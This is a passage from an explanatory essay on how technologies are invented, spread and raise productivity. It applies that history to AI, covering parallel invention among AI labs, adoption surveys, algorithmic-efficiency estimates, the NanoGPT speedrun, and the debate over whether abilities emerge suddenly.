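In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that ideas in AI research often win because they suit the available computers and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Researchers had many of the central ideas behind neural networks by the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them slowly. Graphics processors, developed largely for video games, eventually made them practical. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise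 cats. A year later, another group did comparable work with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

Without video games, somebody would probably still have built chips that do many calculations at once, because scientists wanted them too. But the chips might have come a decade later, giving other approaches to AI more time to improve. Now that chip designers optimise their products for neural networks, a rival method has to outperform neural networks running on hardware built for them.

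Legal accidents can also redirect a technology. James Watt's patents on the steam engine were so broad that competitors looked for other designs. According to Lemley, one of those designs finally made steam engines practical. If so, the patents changed the course of steam engine development and may even have sped it up.

The historian Joel Mokyr thinks chance affects invention more through what a society knows than through who its inventors are. In *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, Mokyr (2001) accepts that someone else would have made the light bulb if Edison had never lived, but he basically thinks no one would have made it if the West had never discovered electricity. Edison and his rivals shared a body of knowledge, and several of them using it in the same way doesn't make the knowledge itself inevitable.

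Mokyr finds chance at two further points. People may have the knowledge for a technique without thinking of it. His examples are wheelbarrows and spectacles, which were within reach before the Middle Ages, and barbed wire and anaesthesia, which did not appear until the 19th century. Even after somebody proposes a technique, a society may reject it because of prejudice or vested interests.

Mokyr's boldest claim is that without the West, humanity would probably never have had digital computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors. But other societies would have had a very long time to invent them, and the laws of physics would have been the same for Chinese or Aztec scientists. Mokyr admits that we can't be specific about the alternative paths. Still, his argument limits what parallel invention can show. Bell and Gray's parallel invention is evidence about what people do with the science of 1876,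 but we have only one history of how people arrived at that science.

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy takes a position between Mokyr's and Mechanize's. He argues that path dependence is probably strong but has limits. Policy can greatly change the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but the major paradigms tend to appear eventually. This is partly because nature has a limited number of useful regularities, which people can discover by many routes, and partly because human inventors, unlike evolution, can look ahead and skip unpromising options.

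The evidence seems to support one part of the Mechanize view more than the other. Electric light, flight and computing probably would have arrived in most histories that reached modern science, but the evidence that inventions come in a fixed order is much weaker. This matters because most AI policy is about order and timing, such as whether good methods for controlling AI systems arrive before the systems that need them.

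### Rival AI companies

In the Mechanize essay's one example from AI, Barnett and colleagues infer from the chip company Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. That two-year gap is short, but it shows only how quickly one company used the chips. Drago replies that AI reached this point early because of choices that didn't maximise profit, such as Google publishing its research on the transformer and donors funding OpenAI as a nonprofit. Those choices plausibly changed the date, but they don't show that anything else would have come first.

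The race to build *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, is a better test of whether rivals can make the same invention. OpenAI released a preview of the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, but it kept the details secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own preview about ten weeks later, Alibaba followed within days, and Google released one in December. In January 2025, DeepSeek published its R1 model with a description of how it worked.

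The timing looks much like Bell and Gray's, but once o1 was out, everyone knew that the approach worked and roughly what it involved, which is often the most valuable thing to know about an invention. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would make DeepSeek more like Hancock, who had a sample of Goodyear's rubber.

In February 2024, seven months before o1 came out, DeepSeek independently published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. Because it was already working in the right area, it would probably have found something similar without OpenAI, but nobody can say whether that would have taken four more months or two more years.

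The same uncertainty affects the gap between the leading models and the best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were still only some months behind. This gap measures how quickly companies can follow leaders who are still making progress, so it doesn't show how quickly they would advance if the leaders stopped. Followers can read the leaders' papers, hire their staff, train on their models' answers and avoid their dead ends, and they would then lose most of that help. A short gap is therefore good evidence that secrets don't last, which matters for any rule that binds only the leader, but much weaker evidence that the followers would have found the same things alone.

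AI is also making it harder to tell independent discovery from a leak. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to a Live Science report that month, Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that Buckmaster's earlier prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced its model.

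If OpenAI is right, this was parallel invention on a difficult problem that mathematicians had worked on for generations, but if Buckmaster is right, a rumour about which method to try was enough for a competitor to finish first. Bell and Gray's lawyers could argue over sketches and filing times, but properly resolving this dispute would require records of who heard what, what was in the model's training data, and what information the agents had access to when they chose the method.

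## How long does it take for a possible technology to be invented and used?

Several people can invent the same thing at about the same time and still be long after it first became possible. Bell's and Gray's lawyers went to the patent office about the telephone on the same day, but both men could have been decades late. A game's tech tree leaves out three delays that real technologies face. Somebody has to make the first working example, then other people have to start using it, and then the users have to become more productive, which usually means producing more per hour of work.

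### From possible to invented

In a 2026 study for his newsletter, *Construction Physics*, Brian Potter tried to measure the lag between when an invention became possible and when it was invented. He used the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate when people could first plausibly have built each of 166 major inventions, and when building it would first have been straightforward.

The plausible date fell within 50 years of the actual one for 64% of the inventions, and the straightforward date did for 90%. About 17 inventions were therefore made more than 50 years after they had become straightforward to build. The gaps were shorter for inventions made after 1900.

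The aeroplane is a typical case. According to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time*, which discusses Potter's results, engines became powerful enough for their weight around 1880, so powered flight became feasible in the late 1880s at the earliest. The Wright brothers flew in 1903. The stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came much later than they could have. René Laennec's first stethoscope, in 1816, was a rolled-up sheet of paper, so a missing component can't have caused the delay. Doctors needed a reason to listen to the chest and some idea of what the sounds meant.

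Marginal Revolution calls it reassuring that most useful technologies appear quite quickly once they are possible. Fifty years is short compared with how long the hourglass took to appear, but it is longer than the period most AI forecasters argue about. We can't use a study that counts anything within 50 years as prompt to tell whether a laboratory with all the right components would need two years or twenty.

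Some delay is normal even when all of a technology's components exist. *Technology as a Search Problem* (Potter, 2026) describes invention as a search through every conceivable arrangement of parts, materials and natural phenomena, and says most arrangements don't work. If that is correct, the delay should depend on how many people are searching and how cheaply they can test an idea, neither of which appears on a tech tree.

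Potter published the full prompt and the model's output for each invention, so a historian of canning can check the entry on canning. But the dates are an AI's estimates, and the errors could go either way. The model was trained on text that explains how the inventions work, which may lead it to underestimate how hard they were to think of. Its training data also includes histories that explain each invention by what came just before it, which could pull its estimate towards the invention's actual date.

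Like the timeline Potter used to count parallel inventions, the list leaves out ideas that everybody missed, which have the longest lags of all. "Possible" here means that someone could have built a working example, even if it was useless. An aeroplane that hopped across a field in 1889 would count.

The shorter gaps after 1900 have at least two explanations. Inventors may have become faster, since there were more of them, with better training and laboratories. Many modern inventions also rely on components that were themselves new, which limits the gap regardless of how fast inventors work. A device that needs transistors, for example, can't have been possible for centuries before someone built it.

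### From invented to widely used

The classic study of diffusion is about maize. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches examined how American farmers switched to hybrid corn, which gave higher yields but required them to buy new seed every year. In each state, the share of corn land planted with hybrids rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. This S-shape fits a *logistic curve*:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

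P(t) is the share of users at time t, K is the ceiling that the share approaches, b sets the speed of growth, and m is the date when the share reaches half the ceiling. The share grows at a rate of b × P × (1 − P/K). Growth is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and slow at the end because few potential users remain.

Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 2 × ln 9 / b years, or about 4.4/b. In Iowa, b was about 1, so this took a little over four years. In Alabama, b was about 0.5, so it took nearly nine years, and it began more than a decade later than in Iowa.

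Griliches explained much of the difference by profit, since farmers switched faster where the extra yield was worth more. Alabama also started late because hybrids bred for Iowa did badly there, and seed companies developed varieties for the most profitable markets first. Griliches called hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing". A tech tree would give it one node and one date, but Alabama farmers had no hybrid worth buying until someone used the method to breed one for Alabama.

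The curve describes past adoption much better than it predicts future adoption. Suppose two technologies both have b = 0.5. One eventually reaches everyone and is halfway there in year 10. The other stops at half the population and is halfway to that ceiling after about 8.6 years. In year 4, their shares are 4.7% and 4.5%, too close for a survey to reliably tell apart. By year 15, they are 92% and 48%. The programmer Kent Beck makes the same point about AI in *Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify*, where he says that early failure and early success look identical.

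The delays are longer for whole countries. In 2010 the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn published estimates for 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The averages ranged from over a century for steam and motor ships to less than twenty years for personal computers, and countries generally adopted newer technologies sooner after their invention.

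Those 45 years cover only the time until a country starts using a technology, so wide use took longer. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that the delay before poor countries start using new technologies, compared with rich ones, has been shrinking, but that poor countries have been falling further behind in how much they use them. The gap in how much they use them is the more important one, and counting which countries have a technology would miss it.

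In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that even software typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass adoption, although copying it costs nothing. Linux, the free operating system, began in 1991, and Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. His hardware example is self-driving cars. In 1987 he attended a talk about one driving on a motorway near Munich, and in August 2026 Waymo had a licence for only about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. The Linux example shows that free copying doesn't guarantee fast adoption. But these examples can't establish 20 years as a general rule, because Brooks chose them and Linux had to replace systems that already worked.

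### From used to productive

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* later applied this puzzle to AI. The economist Paul David answered Solow in 1990 by comparing computers with electric motors.

Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't pass half until about 1920. Manufacturing productivity didn't start growing rapidly until then.

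The reason was largely the shape of the buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Many owners who switched to electricity put a large motor where the engine had been and kept the shafts. This saved some fuel but didn't change how people worked.

The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and use lighter, single-storey buildings. But this required a new factory, and owners whose old factories still worked had little reason to abandon them. David calculated that the spread of these motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

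The economist Paul Krugman agrees that electrification helped economists understand why computers took so long to raise productivity, but he thinks two other episodes deserve equal weight. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without any radical new technology, and the boom that computers produced in the 1990s ended disappointingly early. A long delay doesn't guarantee a large or lasting gain.

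Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson theorise that part of the apparent delay comes from how productivity is measured. A company that adopts a major new technology also has to retrain staff, redesign its processes and reorganise its data. This is investment, just like buying machines, but official statistics mostly don't count it. Measured productivity therefore falls below the true figure while companies are investing and rises above it once the investment pays off. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this pattern the *productivity J-curve*.

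Suppose 100 workers produce goods worth $100 a day. For three years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign how the company works. Measured output falls to $90, although the same 100 people are working, so productivity seems to have dropped by 10%. When the ten return to their old jobs, the new process brings output to $106, and productivity seems to have jumped to 6% above where it started. Full accounts would instead show that the company spent $10 a day for three years on something valuable and then earned an ordinary return on it.

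Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the hidden investment from the stock market, where investors valued companies' computers and software at far more than their purchase price. Including it raised their estimate of the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 by about 16%. This depends on investors having correctly valued what the companies had built. In the first half of a J-curve, productive investment also looks the same as wasted money. Low productivity during an AI investment boom is consistent with the theory but isn't evidence that the gains are coming.

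### Is AI spreading faster?

Americans took up AI faster than personal computers. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, 40% of US adults used *generative AI*, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI's effects to be slow, object that a personal computer was expensive and ChatGPT was free. They add that most of the 40% used AI so little that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes the passage where they say this, then disputes it.

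Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that the share of people in the United States who used generative AI had reached 62% by May 2026. If the two figures are comparable, and everyone will eventually use AI, that rise implies a b of about 0.5 in the logistic curve, half the value for Iowa's adoption of hybrid corn. A lower ceiling would imply a higher b. Growth was extraordinary in the first two years but has since been well within the normal range.

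In 2026, nearly 90% of generative AI users used it every week, but only a quarter of users, or roughly 15% of everyone surveyed, used it every day. Two surveys found that the share using it at work was close to 50% and rising, while a third found a decline.

Estimates of adoption also depend on how the survey question is worded. The US Census Bureau asks companies whether they have used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. Three years into the generative-AI wave, The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom* used those answers to estimate that 11% of Americans, weighted by employment, were using AI at work, and that use at large companies was falling. An office worker who has ChatGPT polish an email could count as a user in one survey but not in another.

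Companies don't expect AI adoption to rise quickly. Between May and July 2026, senior executives in seven countries, including the United States, Britain and Germany, reported on their companies' use of AI. US companies led in AI use, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary of the results. Over the next three years, a net 4% of companies expected to go from using no AI to using some. They expected to use more robots, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data processing, but in most countries they expected to use less generative AI. Executives may be poor forecasters of a technology that changes this quickly, but they will approve the budgets for it.

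The pattern resembles a model of automation that researchers described for Brookings, in which each company decides whether AI is worth its cost. Automation comes quickly for tasks where it is already profitable, then slows because the remaining tasks need much cheaper AI or new kinds of business.

The sources differ most in tone on productivity. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that by late 2024 generative AI had raised US productivity by 1.1% relative to 2022. Fortune calls this modest next to total growth of 1.6% in 2023 and 2.3% in 2024. But those two years add up to about 3.9%, so generative AI would have been responsible for more than a quarter of all productivity growth, which would be remarkable when few people used it heavily. However, the estimate is based on how much time workers say they save, and saving time doesn't necessarily increase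 output by the same amount.

Official statistics offer less support for a large effect. In 2026 the Kansas City Fed found that the recent pickup in productivity was "not yet broad-based", with a few industries responsible for most of it. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh told Congress in July that AI had made workers "a bit more productive" and had not displaced them so far. This is consistent with either the early part of a J-curve or a technology with modest effects.

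Hospitals can use AI heavily without cutting jobs. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. By mid-2025, the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Prospect.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. They mean that it will transform the economy over decades, because its effects depend on several processes with different speeds. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises these as inventing new methods, turning them into products, people choosing to use the products, and organisations and laws changing to suit them.

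A faster laboratory speeds up only the first of these. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they wrote in September 2025 that "deployment is not diffusion". OpenAI can give hundreds of millions of people a new model overnight, so users don't have to wait for it as Alabama's farmers waited for suitable seed, but like the farmers they still take time to decide to switch. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. That share rose sharply once OpenAI made the software choose a model automatically, which suggests that at least some of the barrier was bad product design and quite easy to fix.

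The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals take years to approve software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. But in a study the reply cites, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their hospitals. AI is general enough that a doctor can consult it like a colleague, with no installation or training.

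Narayanan and Kapoor respond by citing an American Medical Association survey. Most doctors surveyed used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 76% and 12% probably comes more from differences in samples and questions than from differences in medical practice. The AI Futures Project is also right that hours of use are an imperfect measure of importance, because one short conversation could determine a government's tariff policy, but hours of use matter a great deal for productivity across the economy.

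The more important part of the reply is that only some users need to adopt AI early. In the *AI 2027* scenario, these are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, understand the technology better than anyone else and can use a new model before the public has heard of it. If they use it to speed up their own research, AI could become far more capable before most offices have adapted to chatbots.

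Electricity was different, because a power company that installed electric motors in its own workshops didn't get much better at inventing motors. The delays that Griliches, Comin and Hobijn measured are averages over farmers or countries, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a few thousand engineers will start using a tool that their colleagues built. David's point still applies inside an AI company, because the engineers may have to reorganise their work before the tool makes them much faster. But they can do that in months, because they don't have to wait for a building to wear out.

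Narayanan and Kapoor concede some of this, accepting in their newsletter that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI comes to improve itself. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, likewise defends the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity of that kind occurs, but maintains that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. They reason that many limits on AI's effects lie outside the AI system, so improving its design won't remove them.

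People still disagree about how much very capable AI could shorten the delays outside the laboratory. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent systems to overcome obstacles such as slow bureaucracies, partly by influencing them. That might speed up paperwork, but a drug trial would still have to run long enough for side effects to appear.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, treat such trials as a problem to work on. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but criticise people who identify a bottleneck and stop there. Their questions include what prevents researchers from testing drugs in computer simulations and how regulators could change their procedures. If simulations could reliably replace even part of a trial, better AI would shorten a delay that it had seemed unable to affect. But researchers would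 first have to show that the simulations are reliable by comparing their predictions with results in real patients, who would respond no faster than they do now.

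## Does AI progress come in unlocks or in small steps?

Slow adoption can make a sudden invention feel gradual to its users. To find out whether the invention itself was sudden, we have to compare each new system's performance with its predecessor's.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) is the most thorough count of jumps in older technologies. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs, and measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose the best machine made 600 units five years ago, and output had been rising by two units a year. A new machine that makes 800 units brings 100 years of progress in five years, so it is 95 years early.

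Twenty of the trends AI Impacts studied had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a century. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. But AI Impacts deliberately picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these shares are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. Only ten events caused a jump of more than a century that clearly broke from a well-established trend.

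Jumps were common in single features, such as the size of a ship, and rarer in measures of what people wanted from the product. Thirteen of 16 product features had a jump of more than ten years' progress, compared with two of six measures of overall performance. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since it isn't clear that they made explosives more cost-effective. The number of jumps also depends on the expected growth curve. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped eleven times between 1637 and 1876 when compared with a linear or exponential trend, but had no jumps when compared with a curve that steepens faster than an exponential.

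Neither of the two AI trends had a jump equal to more than ten years of progress. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition competition that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, though AlexNet's result could be compared with only two earlier years of results.

Counting in years also makes it very hard for a fast-moving field to qualify. Task length doubles every seven months on METR's trend, so ten years of progress is 17 doublings, which would take AI agents from one-hour tasks to tasks of over 140,000 hours. An agent that went overnight from tasks that take an hour of work to tasks that take a month would be only about four years ahead of the trend.

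M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used a finer scale. They tracked the near-best value of 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, from year to year, using distributors' catalogues of about 1.74 million electronic components. They counted an improvement of more than about 26% as a substantial advance. Of 63 runs of such advances, 49 lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79% of the improvement, measured on a log scale.

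The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a window chosen to start with a large gain will usually look front-loaded. The first is too, because chance alone would produce mostly single-year runs. In a wider sample of 204 capabilities, substantial advances occurred in about 11% of the years studied. If each year had an independent 11% chance of one, 89% of runs would last a single year. The data therefore show that large gains are occasional, but not that progress alternates between quiet periods and bursts in any pattern beyond chance. The gains were also hard to predict. When M'Hamdi and Jeong added twenty indicators of competition and product variety to a simple forecast, it became less accurate.

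### Measuring better algorithms

AI has no catalogue of components, but researchers can measure how much computation a better algorithm saves. If a new method reaches the same performance as an old one with a tenth of the training compute, it has a *compute-equivalent gain* of ten. For language models, performance usually means *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text.

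Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this idea to over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. In simplified form, they fitted

L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

where L is the loss, N_eff is the effective number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), D_eff is the effective amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. "Effective" means that the true number grows by a fixed percentage with each year of publication date, so a model from 2020 gets more out of the same parameters and data than one from 2015. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months.

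Other estimates of the average are close to this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three, with halving times of six to eight months. But these averages don't show that the gains arrived evenly. Ho and colleagues assumed a constant rate in their formula and warn that it can't detect short-run changes in speed. They separately estimated that the transformer, published in 2017, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, with an interval from three to 46. The central estimate is equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

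In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) swapped out improvements in a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, the main design before the transformer, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold.

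The researchers then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. They extrapolated this trend to the computing budgets of 2023 and got a 352-fold advantage. A second change, Chinchilla scaling, divides a growing budget equally between larger models and more data instead of putting most of it into larger models. It contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted contributed a factor of 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,400, and the first two account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress came more in bursts than a smooth exponential suggests.

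This depends on a long extrapolation. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the extrapolated result. Their total also falls short of the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' trend by a factor of 6.5. Better data or many small changes that nobody tested could explain the gap.

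Even if the numbers are right, the transformer was an unusual unlock, because its advantage over the LSTM may grow with compute. Suppose the advantage grows with the cube root of compute, so that eight times the compute doubles it. If developers use four times as much compute each year, the advantage grows by about 60% a year, even without new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues find a similar rate, 63% a year, when they compare a later type of transformer with LSTMs. When they compare it with an ordinary transformer, its advantage is twofold and doesn't grow. So one discovery in 2017 could produce years of smooth measured progress, as long as compute budgets kept rising.

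### Many small gains multiplied

Small improvements can also add up to a large one, and the NanoGPT speedrun is the best-documented case. It is an open competition to train a language model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss on eight Nvidia H100 chips as quickly as possible. Everybody can see the code behind each record and build on it. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the first records:

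| Record | Minutes | Main change | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | Starting code | |
| 2 | 31.4 | Tuned learning rate, new way to encode word positions | 1.43 |
| 3 | 24.9 | Muon, a new rule for updating parameters | 1.26 |
| 4 | 22.3 | Improvements to Muon | 1.12 |
| 5 | 15.2 | Several changes to the network's design | 1.47 |
| 6 | 13.1 | Muon's extra work shared among the chips | 1.16 |
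| 7 | 12.0 | Newer version of the PyTorch software | 1.09 |
| 8 | 10.8 | Separate parameters for reading and predicting words | 1.11 |
| 9 | 8.2 | New shortcuts through the network, among others | 1.32 |
| 10 | 7.8 | Less precise arithmetic | 1.05 |

No record was 1.5 times as fast as the one before, but together the records made training 5.8 times as fast. By March 2026, according to METR (2026), 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut training time to 1.43 minutes. That is a 31-fold speed-up, although each record improved on the last by less than 5% on average.

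METR's researcher used an AI model to sort the records by how original they were. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as adopting a new software library, produced about a 21-fold gain, and deeper ideas multiplied that by only about 1.5, for a total of 31-fold. Ideas taken directly from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations 3.0 and new inventions 1.6, much as theories of recombination would predict. The sorting involves a lot of judgement, and a deep idea can make later shallow ones possible. The first record to use Muon was only 1.26 times as fast as the previous one, but two of the next three records refined Muon, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it.

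Progress wasn't perfectly steady either. The record stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025, then fell by 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Over the longer run, METR (2026) found that the average gain per record did not shrink. It also estimated, mainly from interviews with two contributors, that each 1% improvement took very roughly 16 hours of human work.

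The rules of the speedrun favour small steps because they fix the model's size. An idea that helps more at larger scales can't show its full value, but a trick that works only at this size can still set a record. Hans Gundlach makes this point in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* and finds no change among the records that clearly depends on scale. He puts efficiency gains on models of this size at about 1.6-fold a year since 2019, well below the 2.8-fold that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models in general.

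Many of the speedrun's tricks work elsewhere. Training the largest version of GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Willison (2026) quotes a report that a project using many of these tricks could beat that model's score for about $73, although cheaper computing explains part of the drop in cost.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

A steady fall in loss doesn't guarantee that a model's abilities improve steadily. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an *emergent* ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. The smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and similar problems, but scores rose sharply with the model trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOP to make a similar jump on the same tests,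 so the threshold didn't depend only on the task.

Lists of the ingredients AI still lacks can include some it doesn't need. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that its design was the cause and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later passed the test without that change, using about eight times as much compute. A forecaster in 2020 could therefore reasonably but wrongly have listed two-way reading as a prerequisite for passing the test.

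In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and the grader gives credit only if all ten are right. If the steps are independent, the model passes with probability p¹⁰:

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
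|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 50% to 80% barely changes the final score, while the smaller improvement from 80% to 95% makes the model look as if it has just acquired the ability. Quanta Magazine reports that when Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for each correct digit in addition problems, scores rose gradually instead of jumping.

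Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They found that on six supposedly emergent tasks, smaller models were already assigning higher probabilities to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that jumps also occur on multiple-choice questions, where a model gives only one answer, so errors can't compound.

Later experiments suggest that better measures remove some jumps but not others. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models gave to the correct choice on two broad exams. This probability can rise by any amount, but it began to rise only once the model's loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises on a similar measure, with partly random timing. Two training runs that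 differ only in their random starting numbers can acquire the same ability at different points. If so, some unlocks are real, but a tech tree could not be used to predict when they will happen.

The all-or-nothing score is sometimes appropriate. An accountant can't use a sum with only nine of its ten digits correct, so for accountants a model's addition becomes useful suddenly, even though a researcher with the digit-by-digit scores could have seen it coming. The reply by Schaeffer and colleagues is therefore a stronger argument against the claim that new abilities are unpredictable than against the claim that they become useful suddenly.

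### Sudden skills under a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests how loss could fall smoothly even if some abilities appear abruptly. It proposes that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, or *quanta*, each of which the model either has or lacks. In this account, models learn the most frequently useful skills first, and the frequencies follow a *power law*, so the k-th skill is useful in a share of cases proportional to 1/k^(α+1) for some constant α.

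Once a model has learned n skills, its remaining avoidable loss is proportional to how often it needs the others:

1/(n+1)^(α+1) + 1/(n+2)^(α+1) + … ≈ 1/(α n^α)

With α = 1, the first skill is needed in 61% of cases, the tenth in 0.6% and the hundredth in 0.006%. The share of cases that need an unlearned skill is 5.8% after ten skills and 0.6% after a hundred. Each skill is still learned in one step, but the steps soon become too small to see on a graph of the total.

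Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each subtask asked whether three particular digits in a string of 100 ones and zeros had an odd or even sum, and some subtasks appeared far more often than others. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while their average loss fell smoothly.

In real language models, predictions for a few words improved suddenly at one model size, but predictions for most words improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions depend on several skills at once. That may well be right, but a single skill that improves gradually would produce the same curve, so we can't tell from this evidence whether knowledge comes in separate pieces.

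The model also puts skills in a fixed order without making any skill a prerequisite for another, because the order depends only on how useful each skill is. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that this ignores how skills build on one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. A language model may therefore work through something like a tech tree in a single training run.

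Forecasters therefore can't rule out a jump in a particular ability just because the total follows a smooth trend. A safety team that cares about one rare skill, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw, could watch the loss fall exactly as predicted and still get no warning.

### Reasoning models, longer tasks and proofs

Reasoning models are probably the best candidate for an unlock since the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to them was worth about a tenfold increase in training compute, though these models cost much more to run. That is a large step, but ordinary algorithmic progress would have matched it in a little over two years, assuming the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months.

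An earlier form of the idea appeared in 2022, when Wei and colleagues reported that prompting a model to write out its intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only above about 10²³ FLOP of training compute. Someone who had tried to build a reasoning model from a much smaller one might have concluded that the approach didn't work. Scale was close to a true prerequisite here, but developers increased it gradually and for other reasons.

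The length of software tasks that AI can complete has grown faster than the old trend. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, METR's measure of this length doubled about every three and a half months in 2025 and then jumped at the start of 2026, although the tests could no longer measure it reliably. The post estimates that by March 2026, publicly available models had a 50% success rate on software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, provided the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. It estimates that agents could handle tasks of this kind about 20 times longer than they could on METR's own tests.

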